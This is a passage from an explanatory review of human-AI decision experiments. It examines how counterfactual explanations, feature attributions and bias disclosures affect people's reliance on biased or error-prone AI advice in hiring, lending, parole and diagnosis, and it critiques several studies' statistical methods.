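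This analysis would estimate each group's shift separately, with a confidence interval, to show whether people given counterfactuals moved against the AI's bias or just stopped following it. The same data would also show whether the groups already differed in the first phase, and whether the result holds when the 52 people with supposedly contradictory answers are included.

No such reanalysis or independent replication appears to have come out by December 2026. Kuhl and Bush announced follow-up studies with more obvious and more subtle biases, to see whether the reversal occurs there too. A subtler bias would be closer to real hiring software and would make the scripted explanations less implausible. If the reversal happened because weak reasons made participants suspicious, it should then shrink or disappear. Kuhl and Bush also call for tests over longer periods, since participants in the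 original experiment took an average of 28 minutes to finish all 60 choices and the questionnaire.

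## Loans and parole: explanations that disclose a bias

Kuhl and Bush's hiring assistant used gender to choose between men and women, but its explanations never mentioned gender, so people had nothing specific to correct. Other experiments, on decisions about loans, parole and occupations, have tested whether people do better when an explanation openly shows that race or gender affected the output. The results are mixed. These experiments used feature attributions or statements about the AI's overall fairness, not counterfactuals, so only some of the findings are likely to apply to counterfactual explanations.

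### Overriding a biased loan recommendation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had online participants decide about real loans of 10,000 dollars from a private American lender. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They saw pairs of applications from unemployed people, in which an AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk applicant, or override it and approve both.

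Chan (2025) registered a plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, with three versions of the explanations. One described only vaguely how a neural network predicts risk. Another added a SHAP attribution for financial factors, and the last added an attribution that also covered race and gender.

Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that when the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points (a relative 40.6 per cent) more likely to override the AI. These figures imply that overriding rose from about 18 to 26 per cent, so roughly three quarters of participants still followed a recommendation after learning that it depended partly on race and gender.

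The effect stayed the same when Chan took into account how accurate participants expected the AI to be. Participants apparently overrode the AI because they found the penalty unfair, not because they thought its prediction was wrong.

It is less clear that approving both loans corrected the bias. The lender from earlier subtracts 1 point from members of some group and approves anyone who scores at least 4. A member with an income of 45,000 and a debt of 15,000 scores 3.5 and would have been approved without the penalty. A member with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 20,000 scores 1 and would have been rejected even without it, with a score of 2. An attribution can list the same −1 for both. To find out whether the penalty changed the decision, a loan officer has to know the threshold and subtract the −1 from the score, which is only approximate for a neural network.

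A counterfactual can show whether the penalty changed the decision. "Outside this group, the applicant would have got the loan" is true of the first applicant but not the second. Chan's high-risk applicants had a predicted risk above 90 per cent, so some of them might well have remained high-risk without the penalty. Participants might have overridden the AI less often for these applicants, and more often for the others, if they had known which ratings depended on the penalty.

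### Choosing not to look

Many of Chan's participants could choose whether to see an explanation. About 80 per cent chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 per cent chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others a one-dollar bonus that depended on repayment. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The gap was about 10 points when Chan presented the explanation as a fairness check, and it almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the applicants' race and gender. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, in which people who don't know that a penalty is based on race can accept the profitable recommendation without feeling that they are discriminating.

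However, money explains only a small part of the skipping. If 55 per cent of people skipped the explanation and the bonus added about 9 percentage points, people with a fixed bonus must also have skipped it about half the time. They may just have been in a hurry.

An optional explanation will change fewer decisions than one that everybody sees. If 45 per cent of people look and disclosure makes them 7.4 percentage points more likely to override, overriding rises by only 3.3 points overall. The true figure could be higher or lower, because people who choose to look may be more or less willing than others to act on what they find.

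In another part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation while being paid according to loan repayment. Altiorem reports that these penalties averaged 13.3 per cent of earnings and were 51 per cent higher when that person had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered.

This kind of avoidance would probably occur with counterfactuals too. People chose whether to look before reading the explanation, so what they expected to learn must have mattered more than its format.

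### An explanation that people undervalue

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that showed whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate, and again said how much they would pay for the explanation.

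This news should have made the explanation more useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose the gap is the reason for half of the labels, and borrowers with this label normally default 80 per cent of the time whatever the reason. Always predicting default is then right 80 per cent of the time, and the explanation cannot improve on that. Now suppose the borrowers have all earned a certificate, and those labelled because of the gap default only 20 per cent of the time, while the others still default 80 per cent of the time. Always predicting default is now right only half the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). With the explanation, a participant can predict repayment when the gap was the reason and default when it wasn't, and be right 80 per cent of the time.

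Participants instead offered 25.6 per cent less for the explanation after the news. Their offers rose only when a short tutorial explained the logic, and then by 23.7 per cent. The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because a tutorial on why an explanation is useful might raise offers even among people who don't follow the argument. The fall suggests that people treated the reassuring news as a substitute for the explanation, when they needed both.

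A counterfactual could show these participants that the AI would have rated the borrower low-risk without the gap, which is what they needed to know. The experiment suggests that people may not ask for this information even when they have relevant knowledge of their own.

### Noticing a bias and following it anyway

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Participants saw an AI's prediction for each of ten applicants and could not skip the explanations. The AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men.

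Some participants saw profiles that listed the applicant's gender, which the model used. Others saw profiles that listed a university instead, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges. The university was a proxy, a feature that stands in for group membership because the two are correlated. Goyal and colleagues added the genders and universities to real loan records so they could control the bias.

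In each version, some participants also saw a feature attribution, a bar chart of how far each feature pushed the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. The table compares their answers with those of people who saw only the prediction.

| Effect of the attribution | Profile lists gender | Profile lists university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness, from 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
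| Women predicted to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men predicted to repay on time | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |

People became harsher on women whether the chart showed gender or university, but they recognised that the AI was unfair only when it showed gender. The attributions thus increased bias uptake while people were using the AI. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (not the one by Wang and Yin) in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after they stopped seeing the AI's predictions. Kuhl and Bush reported the opposite for counterfactuals.

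Participants' comments suggest why. People who saw no chart relied on their own opinion of a college. Some who saw one concluded that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". They treated the chart as information about colleges, much as Tešić and Hahn's participants treated counterfactuals about an AI as information about how to earn more. Another participant, who had already read that the AI was biased, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

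The attributions also raised accuracy, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. This doesn't mean that the bias was justified, because Goyal and colleagues had assigned the genders so that women repaid late more often than men. Any participant who treated women worse therefore became more accurate.

After the first ten applicants, all participants read that the AI accepted women at about two thirds of the rate for men, below the 80 per cent benchmark in American anti-discrimination law. Some of those who saw applicants' universities also received a chart of which colleges had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

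Among people who saw universities and attributions, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose by 0.10 after the statement about bias alone, and by 0.16 after the statement and the chart of colleges. Without attributions, the increases were 0.04 and 0.06, neither of which was significant. Goyal and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps more when combined with explanations, but the difference between 0.16 and 0.06 is not significant (p ≈ 0.11, estimated from the published standard errors). The attributions had also lowered the ratio by 0.10 before any disclosure, so people who received the attributions, statement and chart ended with about the same ratio as people who had received none of these started with (a difference of 0.03, p = 0.31). No group judged the last ten applicants without a disclosure, so practice may also have contributed to the increases.

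Counterfactuals could make a proxy even harder to notice. Suppose the software reports that an applicant would have received a favourable prediction with a degree from a different college. This is true, but readers can see the connection with gender only if they know that the applicant's college admits only women. If an auditor changes only the applicant's gender, the prediction stays the same because the model doesn't use gender. To expose the bias, the counterfactual would have to change the college along with the gender, but most software treats each input as independent.

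### The same errors behind different words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) kept an AI's recommendations the same and varied only the explanations. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher. The AI was right about eight, and its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

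The researchers had trained two models that gave the same recommendations for these biographies but relied on different words. One group of participants saw highlighting on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A second group saw highlighting on words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". LIME, a feature attribution method often used for text, produced the highlighting. A third group saw no explanation.

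In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation contained gendered words. Participants rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 with gendered words and 3.53 with job-related ones, although the AI made the same errors in both cases. A company could therefore make a biased system look fair by choosing an explanation with neutral-looking words.

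The additional overrides did not make people more accurate. They were right 59.5 per cent of the time without explanations, 56.9 per cent with job-related words and 58.0 per cent with gendered ones (p = 0.26). This is unsurprising, because the AI recommended "teacher" for six women and "professor" for six men, and it was correct for half of each group. Someone who overrode all 12 recommendations to counter the stereotype would have corrected six errors and made six new ones.

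Highlighting gendered words made the errors more equal between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook female professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than they did male professors. The gap fell to about 10 points when explanations highlighted gendered words, and grew when they highlighted job-related ones. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people had only shifted their errors from one group to the other.

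People would not even have needed to think about gender for some of this to happen. The AI was wrong about three of the four female professors and right about all three male ones. If a participant overrides every recommendation with the same probability $r$, the gap is

$$\frac{3(1-r) + r}{4} - r = 0.75 - 1.5\,r$$

The fraction is her error rate for female professors, and the $r$ after it is her error rate for male professors. If she overrides the AI one percentage point more often, the gap narrows by 1.5 points. The group with job-related words overrode the AI least, so the group with gendered words overrode it at most 4.5 points more often than people without explanations. Indiscriminate distrust could therefore account for up to about 7 of the 10 points by which the gap narrowed.

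### Parole decisions with invented bias charts

In their parole experiment, Daish and colleagues showed people a measure of the AI's bias itself. The 48 participants were Americans, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from the same court records that Ibrahim and colleagues had used. The researchers assigned each history to Black and white parole candidates of both sexes, so the groups had the same criminal records and reoffending rates.

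Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, in an order that varied between participants. A dotted line on the chart showed how much less reliable the AI's recommendations to deny parole supposedly were for one ethnic group than for the other. Bars showed how much each feature contributed to this bias. The chart thus combined a fairness statement with an attribution of the bias to features. It did not show whether the AI would have recommended differently if the candidate had been of another race.

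The AI recommended parole equally often for each group, and equally often for people who did and didn't reoffend, so it was unbiased but no better than chance at predicting who would reoffend. The charts showed randomly generated bias figures, half of them high and half low. Anyone who believed a chart and compensated for it would therefore have introduced a bias.

Daish and colleagues nevertheless report that the charts made decisions significantly fairer. For each participant, they took the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, or between men and women, and ignored its sign. This difference shrinks automatically as people make more decisions. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates can easily get one more right in one group by luck, which is a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, one more right answer is a gap of only 6 points. The last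 column of the table shows the average gap expected from unbiased participants who are right 60 per cent of the time. This is a rough estimate that Daish and colleagues did not report.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| With AI | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

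Chance could explain the whole decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation contradicts that conclusion. They could check by drawing eight decisions at random from each condition and comparing the gaps again.

They also report that people became better at denying parole to the right candidates. The share of denials that concerned people who did reoffend rose from 45 per cent when they decided alone to 53 per cent with the AI and 63 per cent with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. The 45 per cent is odd because half the candidates reoffended, so any participant who was right more than half the time must have been right about more than half of her denials. This suggests that participants who denied parole to very few of the eight candidates distorted the average.

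The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (59 per cent without them and 57 per cent with them), but they did lower the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 per cent of the time and the group it harmed 60 per cent of the time, so many of them could not have compensated in the intended direction even if they had tried.

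### What turns disclosure into correction

Seeing that gender mattered led participants to override the AI in Schoeffer and colleagues' study but to follow it in Goyal and colleagues' study. This may be because a biography contains enough evidence about someone's job for a reader who distrusts the AI to form her own opinion. A loan profile with only a few weak clues may leave the bars on the chart as her best evidence. Chan's participants needed no other evidence, because they could treat the two applicants equally by approving both loans. Disclosing a bias therefore seems most likely to lead people to correct it when the explanation names the protected group and they have a workable alternative to the AI's recommendation.

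People are likely to overcorrect when they respond to the mention of race or gender rather than to its effect on the recommendation. Suppose a bias changed a share $q$ of the recommendations that an explanation flags, and the rest were right and unaffected by it. A person who overrides all of them corrects a share $q$ and makes the other $1-q$ wrong, so she does more good than harm only if $q$ is above one half. People can also overcorrect on suspicion alone. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants adjusted scores differently by race although no explanation mentioned it. A mention of race or gender is also an unreliable sign of harm, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite cases in which disadvantaged groups fared better because a model took race or gender into account.

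A counterfactual about group membership could reduce overcorrection because it shows which recommendations the bias changed. It would not reduce avoidance, which depends on who gets to choose whether to look at the explanation and what they stand to lose. To reduce avoidance, an employer could show the explanation by default or have it read by an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

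## Competing accounts of how counterfactuals change decisions

An experiment can show that counterfactual explanations change decisions without showing why, but the reason matters in practice. If the explanations work by making people stop and check, a pause without any explanation might work just as well. If they work by lowering trust in the AI, they will do harm when the AI is accurate.

At least seven accounts could explain the effects of counterfactuals on decisions. People who read counterfactuals may check the AI's advice more carefully, trust the AI less, or resist pressure to follow it. They may feel sympathy for the option that narrowly lost, change their minds about which features matter, or compare the AI's reasoning with their own. The effects may also come from chance and details of experimental design.

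### Telling right advice from wrong

An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them more or less willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate measure for each. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who disagree with an AI and must decide whether to switch. Following right advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With a hit rate $H$ and a false alarm rate $F$,

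$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. Discrimination, $d'$, is 0 when someone follows right and wrong advice equally often, and increases as they follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Response bias, $c$, is positive when someone tends to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it, whether it is right or wrong.

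Suppose a doctor initially disagrees with an AI about 200 scans, and the AI is right about 100 of them. The table shows how two explanations might affect her.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | $d'$ | $c$ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 115 |
| Explanation A | 58 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 116 |
| Explanation B | 50 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 133 |

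Explanation A only makes her more willing to switch, while B helps her see when she should. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference if the AI had been right about 150 of the 200 scans and she had followed its advice at the same rates. She would have made about 116 right decisions with either explanation, compared with 98 without one.

How readily a person should accept an AI's advice depends on how often the AI is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold. If needless rejections and missed errors are equally bad, the person should reject advice only when the evidence they see is at least $P(\text{right})/P(\text{wrong})$ times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right. For an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold is 9. For the AI in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment, which was right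 in three cases out of eight, it is 0.6, so people there were right to reject advice on weak evidence.

Lee and Chew's participants accepted wrong outputs 46 percentage points less often with counterfactuals, and right outputs 20 points less often. Whether they became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones depends on how often they accepted each without counterfactuals. If they had accepted 80 per cent of right outputs and 70 per cent of wrong ones, $d'$, a measure of this ability, would have risen from 0.32 to 0.96. If they had accepted 99 and 70 per cent, $d'$ would have fallen from 1.80 to 1.51.

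Calculating $d'$ for each participant would be difficult, because each saw only three correct outputs per condition. Someone who accepted all three has a hit rate of 1, and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of correct outputs, which gives a hit rate of 3.5/4, or 0.875.

Two experiments from 2026 separate discrimination from willingness, though neither tested counterfactuals. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw an explanation in words, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or all of these. The values of $d'$ and $c$ below are calculated from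 the published rates.

| Shown to participants | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | $d'$ | $c$ | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Verdict and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

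The additional information made people more willing to accept advice but barely changed how well they judged it. Accuracy rose by 5 points because the AI was usually right. Someone who always followed its advice would have been even more accurate, at 75 per cent.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Here a hit meant correctly saying that the theme was present, so $d'$ measured skill at the task itself. People who got recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people who worked alone. Their $c$ was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower with an explanation and information about uncertainty. Neither $d'$ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

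In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, some participants seem to have made a similar shift, adopting the AI's lower threshold for calling a sample positive. People can therefore adopt an AI's bias without becoming worse at telling samples apart.

Berger and colleagues also reanalysed more than 50,000 decisions from 16 experimental conditions, most of which included explanations such as highlighted words, heatmaps or similar examples. They found no clear pattern in either measure. In data without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI followed it only 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, so without explanations people were usually reluctant to follow the AI and poor at telling when it was right.

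### Slower and more careful checking

The most common account is that counterfactuals make people think harder. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020), for example, draws on Byrne's work to claim that counterfactuals prompt more active causal thinking. If that is right, $d'$ should rise whenever people can check the advice.

The best evidence that harder thinking reduces over-reliance comes from an experiment without counterfactuals. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of cases it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

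Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. The others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed the AI was processing the image. When the AI was wrong, people picked the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time if they saw its advice immediately, and 48 per cent with a forcing design (p = 0.003). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

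Forcing reduced the harm from wrong AI advice but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately and 49 per cent for those who had no AI. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference (57 and 56 per cent).

These averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it. On this rough calculation, $d'$ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and $c$ from about −0.5 to −0.2. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at judging advice and more reluctant to accept it.

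Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. A simple version of their argument compares the expected gain from checking with its cost. Someone should check if

$$q \cdot k \cdot V > e$$

where $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $k$ is the chance that checking reveals the error and allows her to correct it, $V$ is the value of a right answer and $e$ is the cost of the effort. Suppose the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, checking catches 80 per cent of errors, and a right answer earns 40 cents. Checking is then worth 8 cents per case. If it takes effort that she would pay 10 cents to avoid, she will just accept the advice. An explanation that halves the effort makes checking worthwhile.

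Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory with 731 people who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy enough to solve without them. They reduced it more when they were easier to use. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer paid more.

This theory fits the contrast between Lee and Chew's therapists, who could check the advice, and the judges Yacoby and colleagues interviewed, who could not. It fits Lee and Chew's laypeople less well, because they rejected many more wrong outputs even though they found the counterfactuals laborious, which should have made checking less attractive.

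Careful checking also can't easily explain the bias reversal that Kuhl and Bush reported after people used a biased hiring AI. When two candidates have equal total scores, people who check might find that the AI's preference is unfounded. This would give them a good reason to ignore the preference, which would reduce bias uptake, but no reason to favour the other gender.

### Lower trust

If counterfactuals make an AI seem less trustworthy, people should reject more of its advice, whether right or wrong, so $c$ would rise and $d'$ would stay the same. Lee and Chew's participants reported much lower trust with counterfactuals. However, this account is hard to separate from careful checking, because interruptions can also lower trust, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns.

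Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tracked people's trust in an AI from one decision to the next. Doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms, and people with degrees answered science questions. In each of 30 cases, participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

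Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. Trust predicted acceptance of both right and wrong diagnoses, as this account requires, but it may not have caused that acceptance. A doctor who finds a run of cases difficult might both trust the AI more and defer to it more.

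Srinivasan and Thomason then varied the AI's explanations according to people's trust. The AI gave reasons its recommendation might be wrong (a counter-explanation) when trust was high, and reasons in favour when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

A counter-explanation gives reasons against the recommendation, whereas a counterfactual only describes a case in which the recommendation would have been different. Some readers may still take a counterfactual as a reason for doubt, particularly if a tiny change would have altered the recommendation. If so, counterfactuals should help most when trust is too high and do harm when trust is already low. An experimenter could test this by showing counterfactuals only when trust is high or only when it is low.

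Lower trust is a poor explanation for the hiring result. Average trust did not differ significantly between people who saw counterfactuals and people who didn't. The trust result closest to significance was that counterfactuals seemed to change trust differently depending on which gender the AI favoured (p = 0.072). Distrust should also lead people to ignore an adviser's recommendations. Doing the opposite makes sense only if they think the adviser is reliably wrong.

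### Reactance

Kuhl and Bush suggest reactance as an explanation, though only after seeing their results. The psychologist Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel their freedom to choose is threatened, they become motivated to restore it. According to the summary of this research in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), reactance depends on how important the freedom is and how strong the threat seems. A recruiter who feels that software is telling her whom to hire might choose the other candidate simply to assert that the decision is hers.

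Buçinca and colleagues mention evidence that unsolicited advice can trigger reactance when it contradicts a person's initial idea. A counterfactual might increase that reactance by adding an argument for a recommendation the person already dislikes. It could also reduce it by showing that the other candidate might have won.

Reactance, or resistance to pressure on one's choices, would explain a movement away from the AI's preference, which most other accounts don't. But this resistance should be strongest while the AI is making recommendations. In the hiring experiment, people followed the recommendations about as often with counterfactuals as without, and they moved away from the AI's preference only after the AI was gone.

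It is also unclear what participants would have been resisting. Only eight reported noticing a bias, and only five guessed that the study was about AI and gender bias. Kuhl and Bush suggest that participants might have been implicitly aware of the bias and overcompensated for it, but they did not measure this awareness. People who resent being told what to do can also reject recommendations without knowing that the recommendations favour women. That would lower agreement with the AI, and Kuhl and Bush found no significant drop. However, their test was too imprecise to rule out moderate resistance, so reactance remains possible.

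*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested a similar idea in another setting. People who saw themselves as experts became less willing to accept advice from an AI that always gave it, and the decline was larger among those the AI had contradicted less often. If they were reacting against being contradicted, the opposite should have happened. However, the experimenters did not randomise disagreement among these self-perceived experts, so the comparison is only weak evidence against reactance.

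### The option that narrowly lost

In the hiring experiment, every counterfactual described how the rejected candidate could have been chosen. When the AI favoured women, participants therefore read 14 explanations of how a man could have been chosen, one for each mixed-gender pair. They may have looked at these men more closely or felt sorry for them, and may have later given men the benefit of the doubt.

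This account doesn't require participants to be aware of the bias or hostile to the AI. It also correctly predicts the direction of the effect in both groups that saw counterfactuals, since the losing candidates in mixed pairs were always men in one group and women in the other. One participant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues may have felt the same sympathy, lowering risk scores for defendants who had come close to the model's age threshold.

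However, a counterfactual also points out a shortcoming. "He would have won with better soft skills" can make a man seem nearly good enough, or it can draw attention to his poor soft skills. The second reading, repeated 14 times with different men and different scores, would strengthen bias uptake. Nobody has measured which reading is more common in hiring.

Sympathy should also have affected choices while the explanation was on the screen, so the lack of a significant drop in agreement counts against this account, as it does against reactance. Sympathy may build up slowly, or the recommendation may have outweighed it until the AI was gone. An analyst could look for a slow build-up in the published data by checking whether agreement fell over the 20 choices with the AI.

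### Changed beliefs about features

Counterfactuals may change what people believe about the task rather than what they think of the AI. Tešić and Hahn found that counterfactuals about a salary prediction made people more likely to recommend changes such as renting a penthouse. Similarly, a recruiter who keeps reading that better education would have changed the AI's recommendation may conclude that education matters more than she thought.

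In the hiring experiment, this would change how much weight people give each of the four scores. It would not by itself favour men or women, because the scores were unrelated to gender.

But this account could explain why people who saw counterfactuals did not adopt the AI's bias. People without explanations had to infer the AI's criteria themselves, and some may have picked up its preference for one gender without realising it. The counterfactuals explained the decisions in terms of qualifications, which may have made people less likely to learn the gender preference. This is one of the more plausible accounts if counterfactuals prevented people from adopting the bias rather than reversing it.

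Testing whether counterfactuals change beliefs would require only a small addition to the reanalysis of the published hiring data. An analyst would replace the single weight for the total score with separate weights for experience, references, soft skills and education, estimated before and after people used the AI. If counterfactuals change beliefs, a participant's weights should shift towards the qualifications named most often in the explanations she saw.

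### Contrast with one's own reasoning

An explanation may help most when it addresses the point on which the reader and the AI disagree. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a 2025 paper by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, tested this with 628 people who recommended physical exercises for others. One model chose the best exercise, and another predicted which one an average person would choose. The explanation focused on how the two exercises differed. For example, it might say that both suit someone's abilities and equipment, but that the first model's choice is better for building muscle.

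People who received these contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than people given ordinary explanations listing all the reasons for the AI's choice. They were no less accurate while they had the AI. The advantage over explanations that used a random alternative was only marginally significant, so it isn't certain that predicting the reader's own choice helped. The researchers measured only short-term learning.

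When an AI chooses between two options, a counterfactual about the rejected option has a similar effect to a contrastive explanation if the reader preferred that option. If she already agreed with the AI, the counterfactual answers a question she did not ask. This account therefore predicts that counterfactuals help mainly when the reader initially disagrees with the AI. With three or more options, it predicts that they help less when they describe an alternative the reader never considered.

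This account also predicts better judgement, but only if the explanations are true of the task. In the hiring experiment, the scripted explanations misrepresented the AI's rule and there was no right choice between tied candidates, so participants could not improve their judgement. Celar and Byrne's results are also discouraging, because people who saw counterfactuals predicted an AI's decisions no better than people who saw causal explanations that didn't mention an alternative.

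### Chance and details of design

Some of the effects may not need a psychological account at all. The reversal in hiring was an unexpected result from a subsample of 130 people, and its credibility depends on how common such effects are. Suppose one unpredicted effect of this kind in ten is real. A result as strong as Kuhl and Bush's is roughly 8 times as likely if there is a small true effect as if there is none, which brings the odds that it is real to about even. With a medium-sized true effect, the result is nearly 50 times as likely, and the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour. (This assumes that the statistical model is correct and the groups were comparable at the start.)

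Differences in the amount of text may also explain why decisions change. *The Drawback of Insight* (2024) compared meaningful explanations from an AI classifier with placebic ones, which read like explanations but contain no useful information. People who were less comfortable with new technology, and people who scored high on neuroticism, agreed with the classifier more often when it gave no explanation than when it gave either kind. For both groups, additional text seems to have reduced agreement whether or not it explained anything.

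If Lee and Chew's participants also became more sceptical because of additional text, their behaviour would still have changed, but counterfactual reasoning would not be the cause.

### Why a measured pathway can mislead

Researchers often look for the psychological cause of an effect with mediation analysis. A mediator is a mental state or process through which an explanation changes a decision, such as trust. The simplest version of the analysis uses two equations:

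$$M = m_0 + aX + \varepsilon_M \qquad\qquad Y = y_0 + gX + bM + \varepsilon_Y$$

$X$ is 1 for people who got an explanation and 0 for the rest, $M$ is the mediator, and $Y$ is the decision. The constants $m_0$ and $y_0$ are baselines, and the $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything else that affects trust and decisions. The indirect effect, which supposedly runs through the mediator, is $ab$. The direct effect is $g$, and the total effect is $ab + g$.

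Randomising the explanation makes the estimates of $a$ and the total effect credible, because the groups differ at the start only by chance. It does not do the same for $b$, because nobody assigned participants their level of trust, and those who trusted the AI more may differ in many other ways from those who trusted it less.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose half the participants are careful and accept 20 per cent of wrong advice, with or without an explanation, while the other half are easy-going and accept 60 per cent either way. The explanation raises trust ratings by 1 point in both groups, from 3 to 4 among the careful participants and from 5 to 6 among the easy-going ones, but changes nobody's decisions.

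Within each group, people whose trust is 2 points higher accept wrong advice 40 percentage points more often, so the estimate of $b$ is 20 points per point of trust. With $a = 1$, the explanation's estimated effect on over-reliance through trust is an increase of 20 points. Since the total effect is 0, the estimated direct effect must be −20. A researcher might conclude that explanations help people reject errors but also increase over-reliance by raising trust, when neither happened.

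Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and gave some of them feature attributions. Higher perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer cases of people giving up a right answer for wrong advice. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the decision, and both of these were associated with more such cases.

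The researchers randomised the attributions but measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility without randomising them. Their account may be right, since people who feel less responsible might well check less, but differences between careful and easy-going participants could produce the same opposing effects.

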